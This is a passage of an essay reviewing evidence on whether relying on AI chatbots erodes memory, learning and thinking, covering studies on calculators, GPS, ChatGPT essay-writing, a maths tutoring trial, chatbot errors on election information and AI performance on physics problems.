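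But one task can belong to two of these categories. Appiah mentions a neuroscientist who uses language models to draft the boilerplate in grant proposals and wouldn't mind losing the skill, since he doesn't regard it as science. For him it may well be drudgery. A younger scientist, though, may discover while writing a proposal that her experiment can't answer her question. If a machine writes it for her, she may not find out until she has spent the grant money.

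### The reply that every new medium caused alarm

A common answer to all these critics is that people said the same about every earlier invention, and civilisation survived. Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026) draw such a parallel in *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked ancient Greece*. In "My Students Use AI. So What?", the linguist John McWhorter disagrees with critics who expect images and short videos to bring "communal stupidity". Education Next's *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright* calls this the kind of surrender to technology that has fared badly in the past, so both sides think history supports them. Cash and colleagues say the fear about AI seems to rest largely on an intuition about what happens to people's minds when they hand over mental work.

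Many of the old warnings came true. Carr, who anticipated this reply in 2008, says that writing often did have the effects Socrates feared. He also cites the Italian humanist Hieronimo Squarciafico, who worried that plentiful books would make men "less studious", and the media scholar Clay Shirky, who thinks most of the arguments against the printing press were correct. Bards once memorized whole epics, as Appiah notes, and writing made that unnecessary. The critics were fairly good at predicting what people would lose but bad at predicting the gains, which in the case of writing included law, reliable history and science.

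This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will make people stupid, but a weaker reason to expect that things will turn out well. The gains from print were slow to reach most people. Adriaan van der Weel, a Dutch scholar of reading, points out on IDEAS that mass literacy came only towards the end of the nineteenth century, more than four hundred years after Gutenberg. People who grew up with books are also bound to judge the change by what books are good at, and we can't ask the bards of earlier oral cultures whether the gains were worth what was lost.

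A tool that drafts arguments also differs from one that stores them. Writing weakened memory, but it gave people the harder task of putting their reasons in order, and it let them see on the page where those reasons failed. Much of the gain that proved Thamus too gloomy came from people who did this work. A chatbot can do it for them, so the gains from writing are poor evidence that people will be fine if they stop writing.

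Defenders of AI can say that a new skill will replace the old one here too. Appiah describes programmers who write less code and spend more time checking the machine's, and perhaps essayists will become good editors. But he also says that people need to be competent before they can work well with a machine, and so far most good editors have learned by writing. A better argument for AI is that students can debate with a chatbot. A student who uses one to find objections to her thesis, and then answers them herself, is having the kind of exchange that Socrates wanted and a book could not offer. But she can also ask for the finished essay, which is tempting when the deadline is close.

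Some university teachers, including Appiah, now offer to read and discuss ungraded papers, so that students who write them do it to learn. Appiah calls this "a salve, not a solution", and thinks that teachers may have to rely more on talking to their students.

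## What studies have found about his fears and hopes

Winchester offered little experimental evidence for either his fear or his hope. Researchers have since tested several steps in his argument that offloading mental work leads to a loss of wisdom, though not in response to him. Most of their experiments last from a few minutes to a few months and measure outcomes such as recall and test scores, which are much easier to measure than wisdom.

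Studies of older tools have had mixed results. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper arithmetic skills, except in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold those skills back. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had relied more on GPS had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it, but they tested only fifty drivers and retested thirteen of them three years later. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner found in 2011 that people remembered trivia less well if they expected a computer to save it. In 2018 a different team failed to replicate another of their experiments, which had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers.

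### Chatbots and memory

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known experiment on ChatGPT and memory. The researchers divided 54 people, mostly students, into three groups to write short essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine, and one had no tools. After the first session, the researchers asked everyone to quote from the essay they had just written. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users could not do so correctly, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups.

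This probably has a simpler explanation than Winchester's digital amnesia, which it resembles. He was describing people who read a fact and then forget it, whereas someone who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT may never have read it closely enough to remember it. In the second session, when participants could expect the question, most of the ChatGPT users said they could quote their essays.

The brain recordings got more attention. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), with electrodes on participants' scalps, to estimate how closely activity in one part of the brain tracked activity in another as they wrote. These links were weakest in the ChatGPT group. This is reasonable evidence that people do less mental work, or at least different work, while writing with ChatGPT, but it does not show any damage to the brain.

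A fourth session came closer to testing for a lasting effect. Eighteen participants returned, and those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, while those who had written alone now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged, according to a summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Kosmyna and colleagues call the effect "cognitive debt", which echoes a programmers' term for hasty code that saves time now but takes more work later. But the former ChatGPT users had not spent three sessions practising writing alone, as the other group had. That lack of practice could explain the difference as well as any harm from the chatbot, and so could chance, since the groups were so small.

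Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative reading of the results. Other scientists gave a similar warning in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

Being able to quote an essay is also a fairly narrow test. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked people to learn about a topic using either Google or an AI tool, and then to advise a friend about it without any help. Cash and colleagues report that the AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter and less distinctive advice, which raters found less helpful. The Google users had to open links and put together what they found, which seems to have helped them learn. Search engines worried Winchester a lot when he wrote his book, but in this comparison people learned more with Google than with AI.

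### Losing a skill, or never learning it

People who ask whether AI will make us stupid may have any of three harms in mind. Someone may do a familiar task worse without the tool, may never learn the task, or may become worse at thinking in general, even on tasks they have never given to a machine. Cash and colleagues expect AI to harm skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, more than basic abilities, such as attention and working memory, which people use in everything they do.

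Their main example of lost performance comes from colonoscopy. Researchers in Poland looked at how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, before and after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients in the three months before, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool in the three months after. This looks like the erosive de-skilling that Appiah illustrated with a pilot and an autopilot. But the researchers compared records from two periods, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. The tool also marks suspicious spots on a screen, which is a very different task from writing an essay.

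*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest trial of whether students miss out on learning when they use AI, held in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some maths classes practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot set up as a tutor, and some without AI. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

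KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test they took unaided. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints and withheld the answers solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test.

The trial shows that success during practice is a poor measure of learning. Even high achievers who used AI overestimated how well they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

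However, the comparison between the two chatbots is imperfect, because the ordinary one got only about half the problems right, while the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes, but students would also have more reason to copy their answers.

Researchers at Stanford collect papers on AI in education, and had 1,686 by the end of June 2026. In their November review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues count only 52 that offer strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the newer ones tested university students, and few followed anyone for long. Schwartz (2026) covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and noted that almost all the uses it examined came with caveats.

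Being so selective is sensible. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that each pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All the papers reported favourable results, and the auditors found them unreliable.

Walker and colleagues conclude that students tend to learn more when they use AI to understand new material than when they use it to produce their work, although neither use helps consistently. In one study they review, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, Canadian beginners used AI to write complete programs that worked well, but showed limited understanding of them.

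Some of the most useful evidence comes from an online maths platform, because the students were not in an experiment. After ChatGPT came out, they spent less time on practice problems written in words, which were easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were not. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the problems written in words, relative to those with graphs. If students had simply become lazier after the pandemic, they should have done worse on both kinds. *PAUSE* (2026), which cites what appears to be the same research, reports that the data covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years.

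Other results are more encouraging. American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI, and some gains lasted between three days and a week. In one of these studies, students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better ones, but lost the advantage when they next wrote alone. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it does not prove that the way students used AI caused the difference.

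Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, sums up the review more bluntly: "Most AI tools don’t help students learn." That is a fair warning to schools that are about to buy one, but it does not mean that a student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis is wasting her time.

### A general decline in thinking

Winchester's largest fear was about thinking itself, and the evidence is thinnest here. Cash and colleagues point out that people who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks but hardly improve at anything else. They see some reassurance in this, because if basic abilities are so hard to raise through deliberate practice, they may also be hard to lower by neglect.

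This is an argument from analogy, and Cash and colleagues mention an awkward exception. Schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly. If it does so by making children work at difficult things for years, a child who hands over most of that work might miss some of the gain. An adult who stops writing her own emails has much less to lose, because she has already been to school. Cash and colleagues leave open what years of offloading might do, especially in early childhood.

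*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which draws on a survey of 299 science and engineering students, describes a possible cycle in which students who trust AI give it more of their work, become less able to do the work alone, and then need AI more. More senior students and more experienced AI users were not reliably more careful, which is evidence against the idea that people grow out of careless use. But a survey cannot show whether the reliance on AI or the weaker thinking came first. The students who delegate most may be those who already disliked hard thinking and would have avoided it in some other way ten years ago.

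### How often chatbots are wrong

How much people can safely forget depends on how often the machine is right. Chatbots hallucinate, repeat other people's mistakes and give outdated answers.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services on common Google searches about the American midterm elections of November 2026. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote got some fact wrong or gave outdated information, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive.

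*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes an earlier study that found fault with nearly a third of answers, but that study also counted incomplete answers as faulty.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in *The Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses across the country, and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated, so someone who checked the source would have found the same mistake.

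Still, people who don't ask a chatbot have to get their answers elsewhere. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge online information, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

The strongest models do far better than this on research problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first thought it had made several more errors, but the experts rechecked and found the mistakes in their own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a related problem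 with other physics tests, in which experts found faulty marking when they re-graded the answers.

AI can do advanced physics and still get a voting deadline wrong, so success at one task is a poor guide to success at the other. The physics problems had fixed answers, and the models could search the literature, run their own calculations and take up to eight hours over most of them. Voting rules differ from state to state and change between elections, and people expect a chatbot to answer in seconds.

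This bears on the definition of knowledge that Winchester gave on CNN. A physicist who accepts one of GPT-6 Astra's calculations has a good reason for her belief, probably a better one than if she had done the calculation herself late at night, but a voter who accepts a polling date from a service that is wrong one time in three lacks a good reason. The experts who found their own errors could do so because they still knew how to do the calculations.

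### Whether people use the spare effort to think

Winchester hoped that people who gave up dull mental work would have more room to ponder. Something like this happens on a very small scale. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had students study one list of words in a computer file and then another. The students remembered more of the second list if they had saved the first, presumably because they could stop trying to remember the first. The benefit disappeared when the computer did not save reliably. This gives some support to the idea of the mind as an attic, at least when people trust the storage, although remembering another list of words is very different from contemplation.

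When people use AI for a single task, they mostly seem to use it to do less work. The AI users Melumad and Yun studied spent less time learning, and so did the students who could paste their maths problems into ChatGPT. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, an earlier Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI can lighten students' mental load, but sometimes "at the expense of deeper thinking".

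This is weaker evidence against Winchester's hope than it may appear. He meant that once a calculator was doing the long division, people would think about something else, perhaps on a walk that afternoon, and a twenty-minute experiment would miss that. A fair test would follow people for months and record what they did with the time they saved.

Doing less work does not always mean learning less. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who treat AI's writing as an example to imitate can later write better without it. Education Week (2025) reports that in the MIT experiment, brain activity increased in people who first wrote essays alone and then used ChatGPT on the same topics. Kosmyna suggested that the timing of AI use could be very important. The result fits the modest version of Winchester's hope, in which people keep the knowledge they reason with, but very few people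 took part in that stage of the experiment, and more brain activity doesn't necessarily mean better thinking.

Chandra and colleagues point out that in theoretical physics, calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, AI agents still choose problems poorly and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting one. Physicists used to tell each other to "shut up and calculate". As machines take over the calculating, Chandra and colleagues suggest, physicists might need to "stop and think" instead, which is very close to what Winchester had in mind.

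But students used to learn physics partly by doing such calculations. Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first projects for young researchers, who could master the methods and get an original result. Chandra and colleagues now think assigning them is inappropriate unless everyone understands that the point is to work through them. A senior physicist can stop calculating and rely on the judgment she formed over years of doing it, but her students will have to do some calculations that a machine could finish for $3.
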